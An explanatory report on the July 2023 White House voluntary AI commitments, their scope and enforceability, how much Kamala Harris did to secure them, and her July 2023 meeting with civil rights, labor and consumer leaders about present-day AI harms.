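# Kamala Harris's role in the July 2023 voluntary AI commitments and civil society meetings

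## What did seven AI companies promise the White House in July 2023?

The voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and trust that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on 21 July 2023. They were not legally binding in themselves. President Joe Biden's administration presented them as an interim step while it drafted an executive order and sought legislation. Nine days before the announcement, Vice President Kamala Harris had met consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders about harms that AI was already causing. Most of the promises concerned models that did not yet exist, so it is unclear how far her concern with present-day harms influenced them.

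The fact sheet for the day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), placed the announcement in a series of meetings that it gave only by month. With exact dates, and with the September sequel added, the series runs:

- 4 May 2023: Harris and Biden meet the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 20 June 2023: Biden meets AI experts and researchers in San Francisco.
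- 12 July 2023: Harris meets consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders.
- 21 July 2023: Biden announces the seven companies' commitments at the White House, with Harris absent.
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies make commitments.

### The eight commitments

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a White House document of a few pages, contains the full wording of the promises. It lists two under safety, two under security and four under trust.

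The first promise was to red-team every major public release of a new model, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The companies agreed to use both their own staff and independent experts. They would examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, whether it helps people find or exploit software vulnerabilities, what it can do once connected to other tools (including physical systems), and whether it can copy itself. The last item on the list was bias and discrimination. The companies also agreed to fund the underlying research, such as work on how models reach their decisions, and to publish their testing procedures.

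In their second promise, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This was one of the easier promises to act on. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) notes that four of the seven had formed an industry body for frontier safety research by the end of the month.

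The third promise was to protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by keeping them in a secure environment, limiting access to people whose jobs require it, and running a program to detect insider threats. Companies could still publish their weights on purpose, but according to the fact sheet, they agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered."

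Fourth, the companies would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs.

The fifth promise, the first in the group on trust, bears most directly on fraud. The companies agreed to develop ways for people to tell when audio or visual content came from an AI system. They could use watermarking (a mark inside the content itself), provenance data (a record of origin attached to it) or both. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user. The companies would also build tools for checking whether a clip or picture came from their own system. The pledge exempted content that people could easily tell from reality and the default voices of AI assistants. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* described the pledge as covering "text, images or other creations," but the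 official wording covers only audio and visual material, not text.

Sixth, the companies promised to publish reports on each significant new model, covering its capabilities and limitations, the uses it was and was not fit for, its effects on fairness and bias, its safety evaluations, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

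The seventh promise was the closest in subject to Harris's July meeting, and also the least specific. The companies agreed to "prioritize" research on societal risks, including harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. They also committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and managing risks. The promise included no deliverable, and almost any large AI company in 2023 could probably have said it was already doing these things.

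In the eighth commitment, the companies promised to support using advanced AI on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also promised to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. The training pledge is the closest the document comes to addressing labor. The document contains no promises about workplace monitoring, automated hiring or lost jobs.

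### Which models, and for how long

Under a clause at the top of the document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The five promises on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reporting refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope." The other three, on information sharing, societal research and great challenges, do not.

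The more concrete promises left out every model that people were using at the time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would "apply only to the next generation" of generative models. OpenAI could have kept serving unwatermarked DALL-E 2 pictures without breaking a promise. These promises also excluded programs that ranked job applicants, since they were usually not generative models and certainly not ones stronger than GPT-4.

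It is less clear whether the clause's threshold was meant to change over time. If "current" meant July 2023, the threshold stayed fixed and more models passed it as the technology improved. If the threshold moved with the industry, a model slightly behind the leader would never have been covered. The named examples favor the fixed reading, but the document has no test for "overall more powerful" and nobody was responsible for deciding which models qualified.

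The administration had a separate policy aimed at systems already in use, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint is a non-binding set of principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems. Its principles cover safety and effectiveness, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. They cover a tool for screening tenants or job applicants whether or not the tool is new or powerful. The White House listed the Blueprint in its fact sheet among the administration's other work on AI, but the Blueprint does not appear in the text the companies agreed to.

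In the second clause, the companies state that they "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the rescission did not undo the companies' promises. In March 2025 Anthropic took the commitments off its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which credited the watchdog group The Midas Project with the finding. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still meant to honor them.

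Whether the end condition has been met depends on whose regulations count, which the clause does not specify. Some states have acted, and Anthropic now publishes a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The condition does not appear to have been met at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a new voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted the accord as meaning that the United States was staying with self-regulation. If so, the July 2023 promises have not yet expired by their own terms,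 at least for a company that still stands by them.

### What force the promises had

The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was firmer in an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*. He promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and added, "At the same time, we do need legislation." He did not name the levers, and the NPR reporter found no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account. It was also unclear who would do the outside testing. The one example given was an event the following month at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where some of the companies would open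 their systems to testers.

Axios found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had met its pledges. The White House could not say when companies would report on themselves or when anyone else would check them. The pledges did not cover privacy rights, disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work or the effect of AI on jobs, and Axios warned that they might become a reason to move slowly on stricter bills in Congress. When Wang and colleagues checked the companies' conduct two years later, they first had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no criteria for when a company had done enough.

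Lawyers saw one way to enforce the commitments under existing law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Four days after the announcement, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* explained how it could apply. A company that makes a promise to consumers, in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, and then breaks it has arguably deceived them, even if the promise was voluntary. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Senior officials of all seven AI companies had affirmed the principles at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on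 their own websites. The states have powers nearly identical to the FTC's.

The law firm Kelley Drye acknowledged that verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave room to maneuver, though the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, not by how a contract lawyer could read it. The firm thought the promises to test for listed risks and to report capabilities and limitations were specific enough to act on. That seems right, but it means the protection was uneven. It would have been far easier to bring a case against a company that released a much stronger model without publishing a report on it than against one that did a poor job of prioritizing research on discrimination. The scope clause also offered a defense to any company that could argue its model was no stronger than GPT-4.

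Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy center at UC Berkeley, also saw a practical benefit in testing and reporting, which would generate documents that the FTC could use as evidence. The prospect of FTC enforcement alarmed critics of regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that the agreement was really voluntary. They cited a Washington Post report in which an unnamed FTC official suggested that departures from the agreement might count as deceptive under Section 5.

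The FTC is now investigating two of the seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, under its consumer protection powers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that these ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subject was possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Neither Walker nor Curi mentions the July 2023 commitments. The request for marketing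 materials suggests that the FTC is interested in what the companies have told the public, but that could mean any of the many statements they have made since then.

California has taken the deception argument to court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about how closely it monitored its models and how securely it tested them. If a court accepts that argument, general public assurances about safety will carry more legal weight than they seemed to in 2023.

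### The second round, September 2023

On 12 September 2023, Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hosted a second group at the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House now described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action." Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, kept the eight headings but changed the scope clause. Its promises about particular models apply to any generative model that is stronger overall than the best one the signing company has built so far. Under the July wording, most of the new signatories would have had to do little. A company whose best model was well short of GPT-4 could have improved it a great deal without having to red-team it or publish a report. The new wording covered such improvements. Both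 versions excluded models already on the market.

The September text is also softer in places. It adds that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case," and both testing and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and existing contracts. Some flexibility made sense for a group that included a chipmaker and a data-labeling firm. Wang and colleagues think the text gave too little flexibility, since companies that largely do not develop models still promised to guard model weights. They recommend separate commitments for each layer of the AI supply chain.

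## How much did Harris do to secure the commitments?

Harris led the May 2023 meeting that the White House later credited with producing the commitments. Her role in the eleven weeks between that meeting and the announcement is less clear. Reports from those weeks mostly mention Zients and his office. Most statements crediting Harris personally date from the summer of 2024, when she was running for president.

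### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Harris hosted Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting was meant to underscore that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). Nine other officials attended, including Zients, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who handled policy. The meeting lasted roughly two hours, according to *VP Kamala Harris Crowned as AI Czar* (2023), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. Biden dropped in and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," Boak reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (2023).

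The White House readout lists three topics of discussion: the need for companies to be more open about their systems, the importance of being able to check that the systems are safe, secure and effective, and the need to protect them from malicious actors. The July promises on public reporting, red-teaming and model weights covered the same three topics. Biden and Harris also raised risks to civil rights, privacy and jobs, but these were not among the three topics.

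The readout does not mention voluntary commitments. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and agreed to keep talking to the administration. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, later said in a June 2024 podcast (Washington AI Network, 2024) that Biden and Harris had brought the executives in "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments," and that "we" then worked on the commitments with the companies. Buchanan had been at the White House since 2021, but he took the AI post only in June 2023 and is not on the list of participants. His account is still useful because he gave it a month before Harris became a candidate for president and credited her jointly with Biden.

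None of the four companies would answer detailed questions from Fox News Digital about the outcome, according to its report on RICentral, *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden*.

In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that she had told the executives that private companies have an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe and secure. She added that every company had to comply with existing laws, and that she and Biden would do their part by advancing possible new regulations and supporting legislation. The statement does not propose a voluntary agreement, though Harris said she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come."

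### From May to July

Five weeks later Zients told the podcast *Pod Save America* that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now." Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported on 9 June that the voluntary approach came partly from concern that regulation would move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

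Boak reported for the Associated Press that by 20 June, Zients's office was developing actions the federal government could take on AI over the following weeks, and that top officials were meeting about AI two to three times a week. Boak also reported that the administration wanted commitments from private companies. The article does not mention the vice president.

Amazon, Inflection and Meta, which had not been at the May meeting, joined the group during these weeks, and it is unclear who brought them in. The administration also consulted the governments of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, among others, about the commitments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

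Former president Barack Obama may also have helped secure the commitments. Biden and Obama spoke about AI by phone in June, and Obama stayed in touch with Zients and Reed. The conservative outlet TheBlaze, relaying an NBC News report based on accounts from aides to both men, wrote that Obama helped lay the groundwork for companies to sign on voluntarily. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, November 2023) also relies on aides for its account of his work on the wider policy.

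### Who credited Harris

The earliest official statement that ties the commitments to Harris herself came out on 1 November 2023, during her trip to London for an AI safety summit. In that statement, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, the White House said she had convened the chief executives in May, "resulting in voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies." Only four of those 15 companies were represented at the May meeting. The document, which was written to promote her trip, also mentions her July meeting with consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders, but it does not describe any work by her on the commitments after May.

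Politico published a more specific account on the same day, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project later reprinted in *FLASHBACK* (2024). Several officials told Politico that Harris had pushed the administration to have a finished executive order ready for her to present in London. One White House official recalled that in June she had asked colleagues for a timeline and wanted the order done "as fast as possible." The officials were unnamed and were describing the executive order, not the commitments. But the account shows her pressing staff for dates in the same month that Zients's team was working on the commitments, and it was published more than eight months before her campaign began.

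The strongest claims came after Biden left the race in July 2024. FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* reported that Zients had told The New York Times the commitments were Harris's idea, but it didn't quote his words. Two people with direct knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that Harris and her office had been a leader in getting the commitments. One of them said Harris saw the need to act quickly, "mobilized the White House" to obtain early promises from the companies, and followed up regularly. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former senior policy adviser to Harris, told FedScoop that Harris had "secured safety commitments from tech companies."

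Fields-Meyer had worked for her, and the two unnamed sources may have too. Zients is the best placed of the four to know, because he attended the May meeting and his office was central to the work that followed. But he was also a senior Democrat speaking about the person his party was about to nominate.

### Who else got credit

In July 2023 the White House and the press credited the administration as a whole. The Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) described the safeguards as "brokered by President Joe Biden's administration." On the day of the announcement, Zients and Reed gave separate interviews for Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). Zients said that Biden was "deep in" on AI and constantly asked about its implications in meetings on national security, the economy or civil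 rights. The article does not mention Harris. A chief of staff would normally credit the president, which weakens her absence as evidence against her role. Still, Zients did not make his remark about whose idea it was until a year after the event.

Biden announced the commitments without Harris. "Kamala can't be here because she's traveling to Florida," he said, according to the White House transcript. He mentioned her meeting with civil society leaders and recalled that "Kamala and I" had met the company leaders two months earlier, but he did not say that she had proposed or negotiated the commitments. A scheduling conflict is weak evidence of who did the work, and three of the four chief executives she had hosted in May were also absent. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023) lists the seven company representatives, and Amodei is the only one of those four among them. Google, Microsoft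 and OpenAI sent other senior executives.

Raimondo and Zients convened the second group of companies when they signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again credited the July commitments to the administration. If Harris had been running the effort day to day, she would probably have hosted at least one of the two signings.

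Reed has a rival claim to credit for the commitments. When he joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in March 2025, its press release *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) said he had "led a government-wide policy effort that produced voluntary commitments" as well as the executive order. An organization has every reason to praise someone it has just hired, but the description fits his job. Reed oversaw policy development for the whole White House, and his contributor biography, Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, says he oversaw national AI policy there.

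These accounts are compatible. Harris could have proposed the commitments and opened the talks, Zients's office could have managed them, and Reed could have led the policy work. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* divided the credit roughly this way. It described Harris as having a leading role in AI policy and credited her with facilitating the dialogue with chief executives, but said the administration had developed the commitments.

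The claim that Harris supplied the urgency is harder to assess, because colleagues also credited other people. Zients told Axios that the lesson of social media was "we've got to move fast." Buchanan credited "the president and his staff," and named Zients, for the decision not to work at the usual government speed. Harris was probably one of several people in the White House who wanted quick action in the spring of 2023.

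Harris probably helped start the effort and kept asking about it, but there is very little evidence that she or her office negotiated the terms. That makes it hard to tell whether she influenced what the companies promised. The scope clause, which left out models already in use, and the vague wording of the promise on societal risks both came out of the drafting, where her part is hardest to find.

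### The "AI czar" label

Some commentators called Harris the "AI czar" within weeks of the May meeting, and some of them meant it as a joke. Legal Insurrection used the word "crowned" in the title of its post. On 24 May 2023, Straight Arrow News published a commentary titled *Kamala Harris as AI czar seems like a bad ‘SNL’ skit*, with an introduction saying that the White House was putting her in charge of a new initiative on responsible AI. By the 2024 campaign, people were using the label without irony. Telecomlive's *A Kamala Harris presidency could mean more of the same* states that "as AI czar" she brought the company chiefs to the White House to agree on voluntary safety standards.

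Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, pointed out to FedScoop that the administration did not seem to have officially named Harris head of its AI portfolio. He called her position at the head of some AI issues "inconsistent." He said AI had been a big push for the administration, but it was not entirely clear "what piece of that push is Kamala."

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, agreed that she never had the title but thought she had done the job. His essay appeared in Foreign Policy shortly before the August 2024 Democratic convention, and Digital Planet reproduced it as *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*. Congress had done very little on AI, so the White House was making the policy, and he considered Harris the most senior public official involved. He wrote that she had suggested the voluntary commitments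 and led the effort to get them. She had also represented the United States at the London summit and met the groups that AI was most likely to affect.

Whether this makes her a czar depends on the definition, and Chakravorti used two. The essay begins by describing a czar as someone with "broad authority to coordinate and direct multiple agencies," even without an official title. Near the end, Chakravorti described czars as having no executive powers but commanding enough respect to bring together parties with differing agendas. Harris fits the second description well because she convened the chief executives and later the civil society groups, and spoke for the administration abroad. The first fits Zients and Reed better, at least for the commitments, since Zients's office was developing the federal actions and Reed oversaw policy across the White House. Chakravorti was also advising her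 campaign in print to make more of her AI record.

### An earlier agreement in California

Harris had obtained voluntary promises from technology companies before. As attorney general of California, she reached an agreement on privacy principles with companies in the mobile app market, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. One term, according to a 2013 California Department of Justice report cited by FedScoop, was that people should be able to read an app's privacy policy before downloading it. FedScoop saw the same strategy in the 2023 commitments.

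In both agreements, Harris dealt directly with a few large companies, and the result was a set of shared principles. Four of the companies in the app agreement, counting Facebook as Meta, were among the seven that signed in July 2023. This makes it more believable that the commitments were her idea, because she had already used the same method with some of the same firms.

This evidence is still only circumstantial. Governments often use voluntary agreements when they want results before they have a law, and Zients gave that reason for this one without mentioning California. Harris did bring up her time as attorney general in her statement of 4 May 2023, but she cited protecting people from online scams, harassment and privacy breaches, and setting up a privacy enforcement unit, and did not mention the app agreement.

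Her California background is another reason to think her role was more modest. Mittelsteadt thought she led the meetings with executives mainly because she already had relationships in Silicon Valley, and that this did not mean she was in charge of the policy. Altman, one of her four guests in May, had donated to her earlier campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination.

The 2023 commitments were also harder to check than the California agreement, and Harris had less power to act on a breach. Anyone with a phone could see whether an app's privacy policy was available before download, but many of the 2023 promises had no such test. In California, she dealt with the companies as the state's chief law enforcement officer. As vice president, she could call executives to the White House and press them, but enforcement was up to agencies such as the FTC.

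## What happened when Harris met civil rights, labor and consumer leaders?

On 12 July 2023, Harris spoke publicly about AI for eight minutes and then met privately with the leaders of ten consumer, labor and civil rights groups. The leaders described harms that AI tools were already causing and told the administration what it could do about them. Everyone agreed that more work was urgent, but the White House announced no new measure that day.

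### Two earlier meetings

The White House had already held two meetings that summer with people from outside the big AI companies. On 20 June, Biden met eight researchers and advocates in San Francisco. *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023) lists among the guests the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Nobel-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. A CNN story included in the White House's press round-up, *ICYMI* (2023), said that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective." Tristan Harris, who ran the Center for Humane Technology, told the radio station KALW (2023) that the group had talked about discrimination, predictive policing, misidentification by face recognition, and disinformation.

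In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) announced that the vice president would convene civil rights leaders, consumer protection groups and civil society the following month. He announced this a month before the companies made their commitments, so her meeting was not a last-minute attempt to balance them.

The other meeting was a listening session with officials from eleven labor organizations. The White House (2023) said in a readout published on 3 July that the session had taken place "today," but the archived version gives the date as Friday, 30 June. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because both versions refer to the San Francisco meeting of 20 June as "last week's."

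Harris does not appear to have attended the union session. Of the six government participants listed, only Ike Irby, her chief climate adviser, was from her office. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended all three meetings.

The union leaders said employers were using AI to track how fast and how well people worked, and that these tools were often inaccurate and tended to increase stress. They also worried about job cuts, unpredictable schedules, and creators losing control of their voices and likenesses. Some had seen AI help, for example by reducing the physical strain of repetitive or dangerous tasks. The leaders wanted workers to help decide how employers use AI.

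### Who attended on 12 July

Harris held her meeting in her ceremonial office in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. The White House readout lists ten participants:

- Alexandra Reeve Givens, Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy group
- Harlan Yu, Upturn, which studies how technology affects fairness and justice
- Janet Murguía, UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization
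- Jo Ann Jenkins, AARP, which represents older Americans
- Lisa Rice, National Fair Housing Alliance
- Liz Shuler, AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions
- Mary Anne Franks, Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which fights online abuse
- Maya Wiley, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups
- Sneha Revanur, Encode Justice, a youth group working on AI policy
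- Susan Henderson, Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund

Most of the leaders ran long-established organizations, but Revanur was 18. She had founded Encode Justice in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a risk-scoring algorithm. Shortly before the meeting, she had helped organize an open letter asking for more young people on AI oversight boards. She told TIME that the invitation meant young people "were being treated as the critical stakeholders that we are."

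Prabhakar joined Harris at the meeting, along with Neera Tanden, Biden's domestic policy adviser, and Jen Klein, who directed the Gender Policy Council. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reported that staff from the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also attended. The OMB staff were probably the most useful to the visitors, because OMB was about to release draft rules on how federal agencies could use AI.

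### The "false choice"

Harris spoke from 1:19 to 1:27 pm, when staff ushered the reporters out, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023). She said she planned to listen more than she talked.

Harris mainly argued that the country does not have to choose between advancing AI and protecting people from it. She called this a "false choice" and said rejecting it was a "guiding principle" for the administration, according to The Hill's *Harris huddles with civil rights leaders on AI* (2023). She said the government should not "dampen or in any way slow down" innovation that improves people's lives, but also had to make sure that "we are not trampling on people's rights."

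This general aim doesn't settle what to do when a safeguard slows a product down. For example, testing a hiring tool for bias before selling it takes time and money. Harris did not say in her public remarks which goal should take priority in such cases.

She was more specific about the risks, saying that concerns about racial and other bias were legitimate and well documented, and that the administration had to be "cognizant of and intentional about" particularly vulnerable groups, according to TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*. She also wanted to consider AI's effect on "our systems of justice" and raised possible threats to employment and privacy rights. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative outlet, quoted her calling misinformation and disinformation "a very big concern." It objected that, apart from older people facing scams, she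 had not explained why the groups she listed were vulnerable. That is fair, but she was giving eight minutes of opening remarks, and several of her guests had come to explain why those groups were vulnerable.

Fox News reported that conservative commentators ridiculed Harris for telling the group that AI is "kind of a fancy thing" and "it's two letters." According to the transcript in Grabien's *Kamala Harris*, she then said that people teach the machine, and that the information they put into it determines the decisions that come out.

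### Three harms

The White House readout gives three examples of harm that the civil society leaders described: scams aimed at older people, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers under automated monitoring. The White House had chosen these examples in advance, since all three appear in almost the same words in a note that officials gave reporters before the discussion. The note refers to "tomorrow's meeting," so it probably dates from 11 July. The readout is better evidence of what the administration wanted to emphasize than of how the conversation went, but participants' accounts show that fraud, discrimination and workplace surveillance did come up.

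AARP raised concerns about fraud. Scammers have long targeted older people, and AI makes convincing scams cheaper to run, for instance by cloning a relative's voice for a phone call asking for money. Attendees told CyberScoop that the group also discussed deepfakes, fabricated images, audio or video of real people.

The White House did not name an employer or a hiring tool, but Wiley gave theGrio the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that discriminated against women because most of its data came from white men's resumes. Harris had described the same problem in her remarks about what goes into the machine. Wiley added that researchers had found race and gender bias in employment algorithms even after attempts to control for overt discrimination. She also cited a medical study that found racial bias in health care algorithms that relied on how often patients visited the doctor. More broadly,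 she worried that such systems would treat individuals unfairly and widen existing gaps in income and between races and sexes.

The warehouse workers were skipping breaks and moving too fast for their own safety because automated trackers were monitoring them. A tracker can hurt people while doing exactly what the employer bought it to do, whereas a biased hiring tool is faulty, and an employer who discovers the fault has a reason to fix it.

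Prabhakar told theGrio that many of the things people feared from AI were "already against the law." She pointed to a joint statement in which the FTC, the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission promised to enforce existing law against companies using AI. This is a good answer for fraud and for sex discrimination in hiring, which are illegal with or without an algorithm, but a weaker one for monitoring warehouse workers, since employers can generally track how fast their staff work.

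Wiley also wanted the government to enforce existing laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. But she did not think enforcement was enough, and wanted companies to find and prevent problems first, "because we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are." If hiring software rejects a woman before she gets an interview, for example, she may not know that an algorithm rejected her, so she has little chance of bringing a case.

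Shuler raised the fear of losing work to AI altogether, which the readout doesn't mention. She told theGrio that some of the AFL-CIO's nearly 13 million members had this fear, and that Black workers had particular reason for it. Government jobs had given many of them a route into the middle class, and people were now talking about using AI to make government "more efficient." She also warned of the "gigification of work," meaning the replacement of steady jobs with piecemeal ones. The readout also omits software that helps decide who receives public benefits and the use of AI by police, both of which attendees described to CyberScoop.

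### What Givens asked for

*CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights* (Givens, 2023) gives the fullest account of what anyone said in the closed session, reproducing Givens's own remarks. She spoke after others had described the harms, and began by warning that the recent focus on generative AI, and on "the long term risks of highly capable models," might distract from the ways AI was already affecting people. She asked the administration to keep up its momentum on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too." Her concern was that officials have limited time and that newer, more dramatic risks could take up most of it, not that the long-term risks were unreal or that the government should ignore them. Washington was paying attention to those risks. The day before, the Senate had held its first classified briefing on AI, with senior intelligence and defense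 officials.

Givens also called the conflict between innovation and safeguards a "false choice," and gave a reason that Harris had not. An AI system that fails or discriminates also harms the businesses and government agencies that rely on it, so there is a business case for testing it properly. This argument is strong for the biased hiring tool, which makes an employer miss good candidates, but weaker for the warehouse workers, whose employer may well profit from the faster pace.

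She then made three requests.

She first asked for a single policy on how the federal government develops, buys, uses and funds AI, based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under it, no agency could buy an AI tool without a rigorous assessment of whether it was safe, whether it worked, and whether it discriminated or invaded privacy. She saw the coming OMB guidance as a "critical opportunity" to do this. She also wanted the administration to give agencies the staff and resources to carry it out, and she expected state, local and foreign governments to copy the policy.

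Givens's second request was for directives on particular harms. The most detailed concerned discrimination in federal and federally funded programs and built on points from Wiley and Revanur. An executive order on racial equity already required agencies to use AI in a way that advanced equity, and Title VI banned discrimination by recipients of federal money. Givens suggested new rules on how those recipients must show that they comply. On fraud, she asked for more resources for law enforcement and for the same rigor that the administration had applied to "junk fees," the hidden charges that companies add to bills. She also suggested directives on AI tools for hiring and managing federal employees and contractors' staff, and on making sure that international agreements did not weaken domestic AI laws.

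Third, she asked the administration to influence private companies without waiting for legislation. Agencies could issue more guidance and bring more enforcement cases in the sectors they already regulated. The White House could set up a task force and shared technical infrastructure to support them, which would be useful to an agency that has lawyers but few people who can examine an algorithm.

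The administration could have started on nearly all of this without a new law or any AI company's agreement. Givens wanted the government to set conditions as a very large customer and funder, and she did not ask for voluntary promises from developers.

### What came of the meeting

The officials and their guests agreed that government, companies and civil society urgently needed to do more to develop safeguards in line with the Blueprint. The White House attached no deadline, budget or new rule to that agreement, though it had announced new actions on AI the day Harris hosted the chief executives in May. The White House told reporters in its note that the administration was planning action in the coming months and that draft OMB guidance would come soon, but both were under way before the meeting.

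The same note said that the administration had already "secured independent commitments from leading AI developers." This probably did not refer to the commitments that Biden announced nine days later. The White House had used almost the same phrase on 21 June, most likely about developers who had agreed in May to let outsiders test their systems at the DEF CON hacking convention.

Givens told CyberScoop that the White House gave no immediate feedback on the concerns about police use of AI. The administration was already familiar with the subject, since Biden's guests had discussed predictive policing and face recognition three weeks earlier with Prabhakar present. Officials may have wanted to consult the Justice Department before responding.

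The participants who spoke to reporters were nonetheless pleased. Wiley called Harris knowledgeable and interested in "figuring out solutions," and Shuler was glad to hear the White House admit that "time is not on our side." Givens said that consumer protection was "clearly very important to her." People seldom criticize a vice president on the day they meet with her, and none of these accounts quotes anything Harris said after the press left. Givens's comment is the most useful of the three because it concerns Harris's priorities.

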